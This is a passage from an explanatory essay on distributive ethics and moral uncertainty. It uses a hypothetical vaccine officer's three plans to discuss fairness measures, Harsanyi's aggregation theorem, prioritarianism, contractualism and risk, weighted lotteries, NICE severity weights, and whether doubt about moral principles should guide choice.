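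The fevers matter if the officer's other weights produce a tie. When each death she causes counts as much as six she fails to prevent, Compel and Offer both score 70. Under full aggregation, the fevers then put Offer ahead by half a point. On a limited view, whether they break the tie depends on whether a day of fever is more like Kamm's sore throat or Hart's lost hands. It seems closer to the sore throat, and if so, the plans remain tied however many people fall ill.

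That is a reasonable way to treat one day of fever in a lifetime. If the officer expects to repeat the campaign every year, she should first add up the fevers each resident will have. Scanlon and Temkin both recognise that a long series of minor ailments can become a serious burden for one person. That person's claim may then be strong enough to count.

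## Scoring options for fairness

In the table, the officer scores fairness by the gap between the districts' chances of getting the vaccine. People often use "fair" in other senses, and under some of them Lottery is no longer the fairest plan.

### Four meanings of "fair"

*Equal chances* means that every resident is as likely as any other to get the vaccine. *Equal outcomes* means that neither district has lost many more people than the other by the end of the epidemic. *Priority to the worse off* means that a benefit counts for more if it goes to someone who has less. The philosopher John Broome proposed in 1990 that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. On this view, if a medicine can't be divided, a patient whose claim is twice as strong as another's should have twice the chance of getting it.

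The officer needs more facts to apply these. Suppose the town consists of the port and the hills, with 40,000 residents each. Without a vaccine, the infection would kill 108 people in the port and 72 in the hills. Some port residents are exempt from Compel, and the hills get the leftover doses.

| Plan | Chance of vaccine: port | Chance of vaccine: hills | Deaths: port | Deaths: hills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
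| Compel | 75% | 25% | 35 | 55 |
| Offer | 52% | 32% | 55 | 50 |
| Lottery | 23% | 23% | 84 | 56 |

These figures fit the original totals and include deaths from the vaccine. Lottery is the fairest plan if fairness means equal chances. If fairness means equal outcomes, Offer is fairest, because the districts' deaths differ by 5, compared with 20 under Compel and 28 under Lottery.

Offer also comes closest to Broome's standard. A port resident is 1.5 times as likely to die of the infection as a hills resident, so we can treat her claim as 1.5 times as strong. Her chance of getting the vaccine is about 1.6 times a hills resident's under Offer, 3 times under Compel and no higher under Lottery.

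If port residents are the worse off, giving priority to the worse off favours Compel, which prevents a net 73 deaths in the port, compared with 53 under Offer. But the hills might be much poorer, and then Offer would come out ahead only if the officer counted each death there as more than four deaths in the port.

The gap in her table measures only whether chances are equal, so it makes Compel look very unfair, even though part of the gap exists because the port is more dangerous.

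Equal outcomes faces what Derek Parfit called the *levelling-down objection*. Under Compel, 20 fewer people die in the port than in the hills. The officer could remove this inequality by withholding the vaccine until 20 more port residents had died, which would help nobody in the hills. Someone who values equal outcomes for their own sake has to say that this would be better in one respect, but someone who gives priority to the worse off does not, because on that view a loss to one person is never in itself an improvement.

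### Harsanyi's argument for a simple sum

The economist John Harsanyi argued that none of this should matter once we have measured everyone's wellbeing properly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he derived a form of utilitarianism from essentially three premises:

1. *Expected utility.* A gamble is worth its expected value, both for each person and overall.
2. *The ex ante Pareto principle.* If one option gives everyone better prospects than another, it is better overall. If the two give everyone equally good prospects, they are equally good overall.
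3. *Impartiality.* It makes no difference which person gets which level of wellbeing.

A case with two people, Ada and Ben, shows how the premises lead to a sum. Write W(100, 0) for the overall value of an outcome in which Ada's wellbeing is 100 and Ben's is 0. Now toss a coin between (100, 0) and (0, 100). By the first premise, the toss is worth 50 to each of them, exactly as much as a guaranteed 50. By the second, the toss is therefore as good overall as (50, 50). The first premise also makes the toss worth the average of its two outcomes, and by the third premise these are equally good. So

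W(50, 50) = ½W(100, 0) + ½W(0, 100) = W(100, 0)

An equal division is no better than giving everything to Ada. The same steps work for any other pair of numbers, so only the total matters.

The theorem applies only to a fixed population, so it cannot be used to compare populations of different sizes. Its numbers also measure how good gambles are for people, and a life that is twice as good need not have twice the utility in this sense. Amartya Sen objected on these grounds that Harsanyi had shown only that some numbers add up, and that calling them amounts of wellbeing takes a further argument. Still, if the numbers are utilities in Harsanyi's sense, anyone who thinks (50, 50) is better than (100, 0) has to give up one of the theorem's premises.

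### Tossing a coin for a kidney

In 1967, Peter Diamond proposed giving up the first premise as it applies to overall value. In a familiar version of his objection, two patients with equal claims need the same kidney. Impartiality implies that it is equally good for either to get it. The value of a coin toss is the average of two equal numbers, so the toss is no better than handing the kidney to the first patient. But most people think the toss is better, because it gives the second patient a chance.

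One good reason to toss a coin is that doctors have favourites, and a defender of Harsanyi can say that this is the only reason. But the second patient would have a complaint even against a doctor who had no favourites and just gave the kidney to whoever stood nearer.

Broome is more accommodating and suggests describing the outcomes more fully, so that "the first patient gets the kidney after a fair toss" and "the first patient gets it because the doctor picked her" are different outcomes. If it is bad for the second patient to be passed over without a chance, the latter outcome is worse, and the toss can be better without breaking any of the premises. This departs from orthodox expected utility theory, in which the value of an outcome does not depend on what else might have happened. People could also use redescription to excuse any inconsistent preference, so they need an independent reason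 to think the two outcomes differ in value, as they have in the kidney case.

Another worry is that a doctor who prefers tossing a coin to simply handing over the kidney should never stop tossing. When the coin favours the first patient, she faces the same choice and could toss again. Mark Machina answered this with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children. She tosses a coin, and the loser asks her to toss again because she preferred a toss before, but she can reply that he has had his chance.

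Broome's reply seems the best of these, but it leaves little of Harsanyi's case against a separate concern for fairness. The total now subtracts something for unfair treatment, but the theorem does not determine how much, so the officer still has to decide how many lives equal chances are worth.

### Priority to the worse off

One way to give priority to the worse off is to add up the square roots of people's wellbeing instead of the wellbeing itself. Raising one person from 16 to 25 then counts the same as raising another from 64 to 81, because each person's square root rises by 1, although the first person gains 9 and the second gains 17. An equal division also scores higher than an unequal one with the same total. Two people at 50 score about 14.1 together (√50 + √50), while one at 100 and one at 0 score only 10 (√100 + √0).

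The square root is only an example. A fourth root would favour the worse off more strongly, and the idea of priority does not determine which curve to use. Someone who is unsure can compare gains like the two above and ask herself at what point she would be indifferent between them.

Risk complicates things. Suppose a doctor has one patient and can give her either a guaranteed wellbeing of 36 or a coin toss that leaves her at 0 or 100. The toss is better for her on average, with an expected wellbeing of 50.

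| Method | Guaranteed 36 | Toss between 0 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average the square roots of the outcomes | 6 | 5 |
| Take the square root of the average | 6 | about 7.1 |

On the first method, the doctor should choose the guaranteed 36, even though her only patient has better prospects with the toss. This breaks the ex ante Pareto principle. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve made a related objection in 2009. They argued that a stranger may do what is best for a person when only that person's interests are at stake, but that when a gain for one person means a loss for another, the worse-off person has a complaint. Averaging the square roots treats both situations alike.

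The second method satisfies the Pareto principle, and it ranks a coin toss for the kidney above giving it to one person outright, as Diamond does. But it scores a toss between (100, 0) and (0, 100) as highly as a guaranteed (50, 50), even though the toss is certain to leave one person with nothing.

### Judging by prospects or by results

The first method is *ex post* and judges an option by how people end up. The second is *ex ante* and judges it by the prospects it gives each person beforehand. The difference matters most when a risk is tiny for each person but certain to kill someone. Suppose a cheaper fuel would save each of a million people half an hour a week, but its fumes would kill exactly one of them, chosen at random. Each person's risk is one in a million. People often accept larger risks to save half an hour, for example by cycling to the shops instead of walking, so everyone's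 prospects improve. But the outcome is that one person dies so that the others can each save half an hour a week.

If the risks were independent, the death would not be certain. The chance that nobody died would be (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37 per cent. With ten million people, that chance would be less than 1 in 20,000, so a government that regulates pollution for a whole country can usually treat the deaths as certain.

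This problem divides *contractualists*, who hold that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. They compare complaints one person at a time, and do not let many small complaints add up against a large one. Sophia Reibetanz argued in 1998 that if we know someone will die as a result of a principle, we should count a complaint for the loss of a life, even if we don't know who will die. Ex ante contractualists answer that each person can complain only of a one-in-a-million risk, which the time saved outweighs.

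Johann Frick defended the ex ante view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) with a case in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a limp for life. Another would give each child a 999-in-1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying because the vaccine didn't work. Frick thinks we should choose the second, since anyone concerned only for a particular child would choose it for her. But if we knew which thousand children the second vaccine would fail to protect, each of them could reject it, because the alternative is only a limp. An ex post contractualist has trouble explaining why the two cases differ, because a thousand children die in both.

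The ex ante view seems to permit too much. A government could draw lots to choose people for fatal medical experiments, and if the research saved enough lives, the scheme would improve everyone's prospects. Frick answers that when a plan has several stages, the government must be able to justify each stage to everyone when it happens. After the draw, the government would be forcing a known person to die, and she could reject that. The vaccine plan has no later stage at which anyone picks out a victim. This distinction is plausible, but if a cheap genetic test could identify the thousand children, it would give the government a reason not to look for them, and it is hard to see how that shows respect for the children.

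In *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* (2012), Barbara Fried doubted that either view offers a real alternative to adding up costs and benefits. If contractualists count the full loss of whoever will die, they must forbid driving, building and most other ordinary activities. If they discount each complaint by the probability of the harm, they permit much the same risks as a cost-benefit analyst would.

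This is hard to deny for risks that a whole population shares equally. The views still differ when risks are unequal, because a contractualist will not let one person face a very high risk of death for the sake of small benefits to many others.

Sven Ove Hansson proposes that a person may be exposed to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage", so a single act cannot be judged in isolation. On this view, a careful driver may endanger pedestrians who benefit from the same rules, but a factory may not poison a village that gets nothing in return.

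An ex ante contractualist would probably choose Compel over Offer, if we leave aside the residents who refuse the vaccine. A port resident's risk of death is 35 in 40,000 under Compel and 55 in 40,000 under Offer, so Offer raises her risk by 1 in 2,000. A hills resident's risk is 55 in 40,000 under Compel and 50 in 40,000 under Offer, so Compel raises his risk by 1 in 8,000. Her complaint is therefore four times as strong as his. If we judge the plans by their results instead, each lets some people die whom the other would have saved. All of these people lose a life, so comparing their complaints one by one produces only ties.

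### Lotteries between groups of different sizes

Fairness may require a coin toss when two people have equal claims, but what it requires is less clear when one person is on one side and five are on the other. Taurek would still toss a coin. A compromise is to draw one of the six names at random and save that person's group, which gives each group a chance in proportion to its size.

| Method | Chance for the one | Chance for each of the five | Average number saved |
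|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lottery | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Weighted lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | about 4.3 |
| No lottery: save the five | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The weighted lottery costs surprisingly little. If *m* people are in the smaller group and *n* in the larger, it saves on average

m(n − m) ÷ (m + n)

fewer people than saving the larger group outright. When the smaller group is a single person, this is always less than one life. With a thousand people on the other side, an equal lottery would cost about 500 lives on average. The weighted lottery becomes expensive when both groups are large, and with 40 people against 60 it costs 8 lives.

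But once in every 1,001 draws, on average, the rescuer would have to let a thousand people die to save one, and could only tell them that they had been unlucky. Broome accepts that fairness can be outweighed when too much else is at stake, and that seems right here. A lottery is easiest to defend when the groups are equal or nearly equal in size.

An example is Kamm's case, in which saving one of two lives would also cure a sore throat. Bourguignon and Mossé, in *How to Count Sore Throats*, use fairness to explain why the rescuer should toss a coin. Without the sore throat, each of the two people in danger would have a claim to a 50 per cent chance of living. If the sore throat breaks the tie, one of them loses that chance, and no number of sore throats is important enough to justify this. Preventing the loss of a hand might justify it, so the explanation also accounts for Hart's looser test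 for breaking ties.

It also has consequences for limited aggregation. Suppose one death balances 10 severe illnesses, which in turn balance 1,000 mild ones. Group A contains one dying person, and Group B contains 1,001 people with mild illnesses. Ten people with severe illnesses then join each group. Some limited aggregationists would now save B. They match A's death with the severe illnesses in B, and A's severe illnesses with 1,000 of the mild ones in B, which leaves one mild illness over. But Bourguignon and Mossé point out that saving B because of this one mild illness would deprive the dying person of a 50 per cent chance of life, just as letting the sore throat decide would. Anyone who tosses a coin in Kamm's case should therefore not save B outright.

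Things are less clear when many people are in danger. If a rescuer can save only one of *N* people, a fair lottery gives each of them a 1/*N* chance. When *N* is in the billions, this chance is so small that a sore throat might reasonably outweigh it. But using the sore throat to decide would take a fair chance away from billions of people instead of one. Bourguignon and Mossé leave both answers open, and note that the first fits naturally with ex ante views. The whole explanation also assumes that fairness requires a random choice between equal claims, which Henning has questioned.

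### NICE's severity weights

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides which medicines the health service in England should pay for, uses a form of priority to the worse off. It measures benefits in *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. Since January 2022 it has given extra weight to QALYs gained by patients with severe conditions. Wailoo (2024), in *A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations*, sets out the two measures of severity:

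absolute shortfall = QALYs expected without the condition − QALYs expected with it

proportional shortfall = absolute shortfall ÷ QALYs expected without the condition

| Weight on each QALY gained | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.85 | Less than 12 |
| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | At least 0.95 | At least 18 |

NICE uses whichever measure gives the higher weight. In Wailoo's example, patients aged 20 would normally live to 80 in full health but will live to 70 at half of full health. They can expect 25 QALYs instead of 60, an absolute shortfall of 35 and a proportional shortfall of 0.583. In practice, NICE discounts future years by 3.5 per cent a year, which reduces the absolute shortfall to between 13 and 14. A treatment for these patients would therefore get a weight of 1.2.

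These weights were still in force when Wailoo updated the guide in September 2026. NICE's normal limit is now £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, so a weight of 1.7 raises it to £42,500 to £59,500.

The scheme measures only the health people will lose from now on. Someone who has been ill all her life gets no extra weight for her past suffering, though many people would say it makes her worse off. The two measures also treat age differently. In *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*, Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues found that in every decision with an absolute shortfall above 18, the patients' starting age was below 20. From about age 62, people have fewer than 12 discounted QALYs left to lose, so they can normally qualify only on the proportional measure. Because the weights rise in steps, a small difference in shortfall can change the weight a treatment gets. One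 lung cancer treatment that would probably have received extra weight under the previous rules got none, because the proportional shortfall was just under 0.85.

NICE designed the weights to be "opportunity cost neutral" in total health, but only compared with the rule they replaced, which gave extra weight to treatments that extended life for people who were about to die. Wailoo and colleagues explain that NICE set the cut-offs to match the old rule's average weight per decision. NICE's *Review of the implementation of the severity modifier* (2024) found an average of 1.125 across 91 decisions, close to the 1.116 that the same weights would have produced in earlier decisions. The weights applied to 35 per cent of decisions, while the old rule had applied to 18 per cent.

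Weights that are neutral in this sense can still reduce the total number of QALYs. Suppose the same money could buy either 10 QALYs for severely ill patients or 16 for others. At a weight of 1.7, the 10 count as 17, so NICE would choose them and give up 6 QALYs. The total loss depends on which other treatments the health service would have provided, so it can't be calculated from the average weight alone.

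The public may want to give up more. *Is NICE Too Severe With Severity?*, a survey of 997 people in England and Wales, found that respondents on average considered a condition severe at a proportional shortfall of about 50 per cent and very severe at about 65 per cent, compared with NICE's cut-offs of 85 and 95 per cent. According to NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026), a larger study of people's preferences began its main phase in January 2026 and should report by the end of 2027.

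### A weighted lottery for a scarce COVID-19 drug

Some American hospitals used lotteries to allocate scarce drugs during the pandemic. The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center held one for the antiviral remdesivir in 2020 and began another in December 2021 for an antibody drug that protected people with weak immune systems. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) describes the first round of the antibody lottery. The hospitals had 450 doses and more than 200,000 patients who might have qualified, so they limited the draw to the 10,834 at greatest risk. Patients from disadvantaged neighbourhoods got two entries, and everyone else in the draw got one.

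An equal lottery would have given each person a chance of about 4.2 per cent. The extra entries raised this to about 7.1 per cent for people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods and lowered it to about 3.6 per cent for everyone else. People from these neighbourhoods made up 16.6 per cent of the group and won 29.1 per cent of the doses.

But only 125 of the 450 winners received the drug in that round. Many declined it, and others did not answer the phone or turned out to be ineligible. Of the 41 Black patients who won a dose, 3 received it, compared with 118 of 402 White patients. A better chance in the draw did not make up for the other obstacles, so the vaccine officer has reason to check who attends her clinics as well as how she distributes the doses.

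McCreary and colleagues did not estimate whether the extra entries reduced the total health benefit, or by how much. The extra entries may have reduced it only slightly or even increased it, because people in disadvantaged neighbourhoods were more likely to catch the virus and pass it on. Supply also improved quickly. The hospitals eventually offered the drug to everyone in the highest-risk group and ended the lottery in February 2022, so for these patients losing the first draw meant a delay of weeks.

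## Deciding whether doubt about the principles should affect the choice

The officer has scored her plans, and wellbeing favours Compel, while harm-avoidance and equal chances favour Lottery. Some philosophers think her credences in the three principles, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, should make no difference to her choice, though it seems natural to use them. In their view, she ought to do what the correct principle requires, given the facts as she believes them, regardless of which principle she thinks is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view *externalism*, because it makes what a person ought to do depend on moral truths outside her own mind.

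An externalist holds that the officer ought to choose Compel if wellbeing is the only correct principle, and Lottery if harm-avoidance or fairness is. Offer could be right only if the correct moral view gives weight to more than one principle.

### Why moral doubt seems to matter

MacAskill and colleagues describe Jane, who is choosing between foie gras and vegetarian risotto and would enjoy them equally. She thinks it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral value, but she isn't sure. The risotto is the better choice if animal welfare matters and no worse if it doesn't, so her doubt gives her a reason to order the risotto.

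The encyclopedia gives a case with more at stake. Suppose you are 49 per cent confident that the members of some species have moral standing, and you could do them massive harm to give one human a very slight benefit. You think the harm probably doesn't matter morally, yet going ahead seems reckless.

The case of Susan, who had to divide a drug between a woman and a chimpanzee, provides another argument. MacAskill and colleagues suppose that she could pay $5 for a letter from her future self, who has thought for a long time about what chimpanzee welfare is worth. Buying the letter and following it seems sensible. But whichever view is correct, she would do slightly better by giving the whole vial to the right patient and keeping the $5. Someone who thinks she simply ought to do what is in fact right therefore cannot explain why she should buy the letter.

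Podgorski argued in 2020 that people who ignore their moral beliefs will sometimes choose an act that is certain to be morally worse than another they could have chosen. According to the encyclopedia, this can happen when a person's moral and factual beliefs depend on one another. For example, a donor might believe that giving money to a hospital or to a chimpanzee sanctuary has moral value, but not both, and that each is equally likely to be the right cause. She is certain that a colleague knows which it is. The colleague has set up a fund for that cause but won't name it. She can put £1,000 into the fund or split the money equally between the two causes herself, in which case a sponsor will raise each half to £600.

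| Option | If only the hospital has value | If only the sanctuary has value |
|---|---|---|
| Pay into the fund | £1,000 to the hospital | £1,000 to the sanctuary |
| Divide the money | £600 to the hospital | £600 to the sanctuary |

The donor knows that the fund will do more good. But an externalist sets aside the donor's moral credences and keeps her factual ones, including her 50 per cent credence that the fund supports the hospital. If only the hospital has value, the fund then seems to offer an even chance of £1,000, or £500 on average, which is less than £600. The same is true if only the sanctuary has value, so the externalist recommends dividing the money whichever view is correct.

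The externalist could reply that if only the hospital has value, the colleague must have chosen the hospital, so the donor should treat that choice as certain. This reply gives the right answer, but only by relying on the donor's belief that her colleague is right about morality, which is itself partly a moral belief.

### Caring about rightness as such

Weatherson (2014) defends externalism in *Running Risks Morally*, though he admits that it isn't particularly intuitive. In one case, Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and finds an unmarked bottle that almost certainly contains sweetener but might contain arsenic. It would be wrong for her to use it. In another, Martha would like a steak and is almost sure that eating meat is permissible. Weatherson thinks that if she is right, she does nothing wrong by eating the steak, even though, given her own beliefs, she too is taking a risk.

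To explain the difference, Weatherson compares Martha with Bob, who is nearly certain that looking at art is not good for people in itself. Bob doesn't enjoy art and has nothing more to learn from it. He could stop at a gallery on his way home just in case he is wrong about what makes a life go well, but that would be a strange reason to go. He would be pursuing his own welfare, whatever that turned out to be, and not health, friendship or anything else that he actually values. Similarly, if Martha gives up the steak only because eating it might be wrong, she seems to care about morality in the abstract and not about the cow. The philosopher Michael Smith called this kind of motive a "fetish", since good people care about honesty, justice and the welfare of their friends, not just about doing whatever is right.

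In *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation* (2016), Andrew Sepielli identifies three claims that Weatherson needs, and rejects them all.

The first objection is that anyone who acts on moral doubt must be moved by rightness as such. Sepielli replies that Martha may be moved by the cow's interests, though less strongly than if she were sure they mattered, just as someone may drive to a shop that is only possibly open. The reply is even easier when a person doubts only how much something matters. A hospital board unsure how to weigh autonomy against wellbeing can care about both. Weatherson also allows that someone may reasonably avoid an act because it might be cowardly or might take unfair advantage of others. MacAskill and colleagues think this concession is enough, because people can be moved by such considerations while uncertain how much they weigh.

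The second claim is that concern for rightness as such is a bad motive. But Smith criticised people who have no other moral motive. A person can care directly about her friends and about animals and still want to do the right thing when she doesn't know what it is. MacAskill and colleagues think that someone with no concern for rightness would be deficient too, because discovering that she had been acting wrongly ought to change what she cares about.

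Weatherson's argument also works only if bad motives count against the rule a person acts on. Sepielli thinks bad motives reflect only on the person. If someone gives to famine relief to impress her neighbours, we may think less of her, but we don't conclude she should have kept the money.

The officer can be moved by deaths and by unfair treatment without making a fetish of morality. Weatherson's objection has more force when the doubt is very abstract. Dan Moller imagined Frank, the dean of a medical school, who must choose between two research plans. One involves slightly less paperwork, but four of his ten ethical advisers think it would be a moral catastrophe, while all ten accept the other. It seems terrible for Frank to choose the first plan to save himself some paperwork. Weatherson replies that the four advisers probably know something about its effects that Frank doesn't. If everyone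 knows all the effects, and the four object only because they accept Kant's categorical imperative as the test of right action, Weatherson thinks Frank may ignore them. That is plausible if their objection has so little to do with anyone's interests, but much less plausible if they think the plan wrongs the research subjects.

### Moral ignorance as an excuse

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues that people's moral beliefs normally do not affect what they should do. In one example, Anne gives her dying husband what she has every reason to believe is a cure, but it is poison. She is blameless because she did what she should have done given her beliefs. If moral beliefs affected what people should do in the same way, someone who was certain of a terrible moral view would be blameless when he acted on it. Harman rejects this because she thinks that false moral views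 do not excuse people.

Weatherson adapts a case of Harman's that makes it plausible that moral ignorance is no excuse, though Harman doesn't try to prove this. Hannah takes her spouse to a good restaurant, where the food turns out to be bad and makes him ill. Hannibal, a father in the 1950s, saves for his son's university education but not his daughter's, because he sincerely believes this is how one should treat sons and daughters. When they realise their mistakes, Hannah has no reason to reproach herself, but Hannibal ought to feel guilty and ashamed.

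Harman also describes a father who has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He is 90 per cent sure that he ought to keep the promise, but after listening to a speaker who thinks it gravely wrong to teach women to drive, he has a 10 per cent credence in that view. If the wrong would be serious enough on the speaker's view, weighing stakes by credence implies that he should not teach her. Harman thinks that he should, and that his daughter could reasonably resent him if he refused. By contrast, Harman agrees that a police officer should not practise her shooting if there is a 10 per cent chance that a cleaner is behind the target, because the officer's doubt is about the facts.

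One reply is to separate advice from blame. A person may do the most sensible thing given her moral beliefs and still be to blame for it. Harman answers that a "should" that depends on the person's moral beliefs in this way would be uninteresting. She compares it to asking what Nora should believe about the age of the earth if she considers only Tom's word that it is 6,000 years old and ignores everything scientists have told her. Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, replies that Nora is ignoring evidence for no reason, whereas a person in moral doubt needs to know what her best attempt at doing right would be. She can't get this from the instruction to follow the correct moral theory, because she doesn't know which theory that is.

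Sepielli also argues that the probability of a moral view matters, not a particular person's confidence in it. He puts the probability that women have a "proper role" that excludes driving at about zero, so the father has no reason to break his promise, however confident he is in that view. This gives the right result but concedes something to Harman. A person with badly distorted moral beliefs will probably misjudge the probabilities too, and will then fail to follow Sepielli's rule for the same reason that he failed to follow the true morality, so the rule mainly helps people whose doubts are reasonable.

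### Comparisons that may be impossible

Brian Hedden's argument is more technical. In the encyclopedia's summary, he holds that any rule that takes moral beliefs into account would require comparing how much is at stake on different moral theories, and that nobody can do this. In the footbridge case, it would mean judging whether letting the five die is more seriously wrong according to utilitarianism than pushing the stranger is according to Kantianism. Hedden concludes that people should ignore their moral credences altogether.

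That conclusion is too strong. Jane can choose the risotto without comparing theories, because it is at least as good on both. A person could also follow the theory she thinks most probable, which requires no comparison either. If someone is sure that two things matter but unsure how much one of them matters, she can use the other as a common measure. For example, the officer doubted only whether the penalty for a death caused by the vaccine should be 2, 3 or 4, and the value of a death prevented was the same in each case.

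The difficulty returns when she is unsure which single principle should decide. None of her plans is at least as good as another on all three principles, so she can't choose as Jane does. Hedden is right that she can't weigh the stakes without some way to compare them, and philosophers have proposed several.

### What a person in doubt can do

Some philosophers accept part of each side's case. Chelsea Rosenthal distinguishes *substantive* duties from *procedural* duties, which concern how a person should try to meet the substantive ones. If eating meat is permissible but Martha thinks it may not be, she breaks no substantive duty by eating it, but she may break a procedural one by taking the risk.

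Hicks, in *Non-Ideal Prescriptions for the Morally Uncertain*, assumes that people ought to do only what they can do, and understands "can" strictly. Ayo, a doctor, has enough of a drug to cure either two patients or a third, who needs a larger dose because of a disability. Ayo wants to help as many people as possible but is afraid of discriminating against the disabled patient. Ayo could also ask the hospital's ethicist and follow the advice. Hicks thinks a doctor this conscientious and cautious could not deliberately take either of the riskier options without first becoming a different sort of person. Asking the ethicist is therefore the best Ayo can do, and so what Ayo ought to do, even if treating the third patient straight away would be better.

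On this view, the moral truth determines which acts are best, and a person's doubts affect which of them she can perform. Doubt may also give her reason to resolve it before acting or, if she can't, to take advice or choose a cautious option. Hicks can also explain why someone torn only between torturing puppies and torturing kittens should do neither. If he can take a nap instead, he should, even though neither of the moral views he takes seriously recommends it.

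One drawback is that people with the same moral beliefs can have different duties because of their temperaments. A doctor who cared less about doing wrong might be able to take the risk that Ayo can't, and would then have to take it if it led to the better result. It is strange that conscientiousness should lower the standard a person has to meet. Hicks also accepts that people often can't use the theory to decide what to do, because a person in moral doubt may not know which available act is best. The officer could still follow the practical advice to resolve the doubt or work around it, since that advice doesn't depend on the strict meaning of "can".

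### Doubt about how to act in doubt

A person who is unsure about morality can also be unsure which rule to use for choosing under that uncertainty. Weatherson illustrates this with someone who gives credences of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 to moral theories X, Y and Z. She has three options, having mistakenly rejected a fourth that is the right one. A score of 0 means that a theory permits an option, and a negative score measures how wrong the option is under that theory.

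| Option | X (0.5) | Y (0.1) | Z (0.4) | Chance that it is permissible | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0.6 | −8 |
| C | 0 | −30 | −10 | 0.5 | −7 |
| D | −1 | −5 | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |

Lockhart's main principle favours B, the option most likely to be permissible. Sepielli has defended choosing the option with the highest expected score, which favours D. (Weatherson gives D an expected score of −2, but this doesn't affect the ranking.) She can't decide between these rules, so she avoids whatever either ranks last and chooses C. But she might doubt that rule too. Weatherson concludes that every theorist must eventually hold people to some standard that those people could sincerely reject, and thinks that standard might as well be the moral truth.

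MacAskill and colleagues reply that a person could have doubts at any given level without having them at every level at once. People have limited minds, and hardly anyone can make sense of doubt at the fourth level. MacAskill and colleagues suggest following the rule at the lowest level where a person has no doubts.

Sepielli adds in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty* that externalists face the same regress about factual doubt. Jill may wonder whether to choose the drug with the highest expected value or to be more cautious, and then wonder how to settle that question. If the regress were a good reason to ignore moral doubt, it would be an equally good reason to ignore doubt about which drug will kill the patient.

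Sepielli also thinks that rules at higher and higher levels are likely to converge on the same recommendation. Even if they don't settle on one act, they may agree in ruling some acts out. Philip Trammell has proved that convergence does occur under certain conditions, and a simple example shows why these matter. Suppose two rules give an option scores of 60 and 40. At the next level, one rule gives the higher score a weight of 0.6 and the lower a weight of 0.4, and the other does the reverse. Their results are

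0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52

0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 48

If the same two rules apply again at the next level, the scores are 50.4 and 49.6. The gap shrinks to a fifth of its size each time, so the scores approach 50. But if one rule always took the higher score and the other always took the lower, the scores would stay at 60 and 40 at every level.

Trammell's proof requires that choiceworthiness comes in amounts, not just rankings, and that some further conditions hold, which are too weak to single out one decision rule. The person in Weatherson's case could not apply it directly, because one of her rules scores options by their chance of being permissible, the other scores them by their expected score, and she has no way to convert between the two. Hedden's problem about comparing theories therefore also arises for decision rules. Convergence also doesn't guarantee that the recommendation is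 right. Still, the regress seems a weak reason to ignore moral doubt, because everyone who acts under uncertainty has to stop deliberating at some point.

### Setting credences without test results

If the officer's credences are to affect her choice, she needs to set them with some care, even though she can't check fundamental moral claims against results. Many philosophers think such claims are necessarily true or necessarily false. Someone can still be unsure of a necessary truth, as schoolchildren often are in arithmetic, though some philosophers conclude from this necessity that the claims' probability can only be 1 or 0.

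Arguments can still raise or lower a moral credence by degrees. Sepielli gives the example of the doctrine of double effect, which is more lenient about harm caused as a side effect than about intended harm. If the doctrine is false, there is one less reason not to push the stranger off the footbridge, so pushing him is more likely to be right. It isn't certain, because there may be other reasons not to push him. The officer can do the same with harm-avoidance by listing the arguments for it and asking, for each one, how confident she would still be if it failed. If two arguments rest on the same intuition about the footbridge, she shouldn't count that intuition twice.

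Disagreement is also evidence that one's view may be wrong. When two people add up a restaurant bill in their heads and get different totals, each should think her own total is quite likely wrong. MacAskill and colleagues think moral disagreement between thoughtful people is more like this than like a disagreement between two people who have each checked the bill repeatedly on paper. On this view, if equally informed people reject the officer's favourite principle, she should be less confident in it. She should not just count the people on each side, though, because people who share teachers and traditions may also share mistakes.

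She should also allow for overconfidence. In one study that MacAskill and colleagues cite, people who put their chance of being wrong at one in a million were wrong 13 per cent of the time. Ethical beliefs can't be checked against test results in this way, so the best substitute may be a record of one's own changes of mind. If a person is 99 per cent sure of utilitarianism and rejects it a year later, she was probably too confident, and she should allow for this in her next beliefs. But a person who never changes her mind may just be stubborn, so a stable record doesn't show that her credences are sound.

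### When the credences are vague

The officer may still be unable to narrow her credence in wellbeing further than 0.35 to 0.55. Often the imprecision doesn't affect the choice. Take the harm to the species that may have moral standing, and suppose that the human benefit is worth 1 and the harm is worth −1,000 if the animals count. If you go by the average, you should refrain whenever your credence in their moral standing is above 1 in 1,000, so it makes no difference whether that credence is 20 or 60 per cent.

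In the vaccine case it can matter. Compel is the best plan on wellbeing, and Lottery is best on both of the other principles, so Compel is more likely than Lottery to be best only if the officer's credence in wellbeing is above one half. Her range includes figures on both sides of one half, so she can't say which plan is more likely to be best. She has no reason to prefer the midpoint, 0.45, to 0.52, and choosing it would hide that. It is more honest to work through the choice at both ends of the range. If the same plan is best throughout, the exact figure doesn't matter. If not, her credences don't settle the choice, and she can think further about the arguments or look for a plan that does reasonably well at both ends.

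## Choosing by probability alone or by probability and stakes

Suppose the officer settles on her original credences of 0.45 in wellbeing, 0.30 in harm-avoidance and 0.25 in fairness. She still needs a rule for turning them into a choice, and philosophers have mainly debated three such rules.

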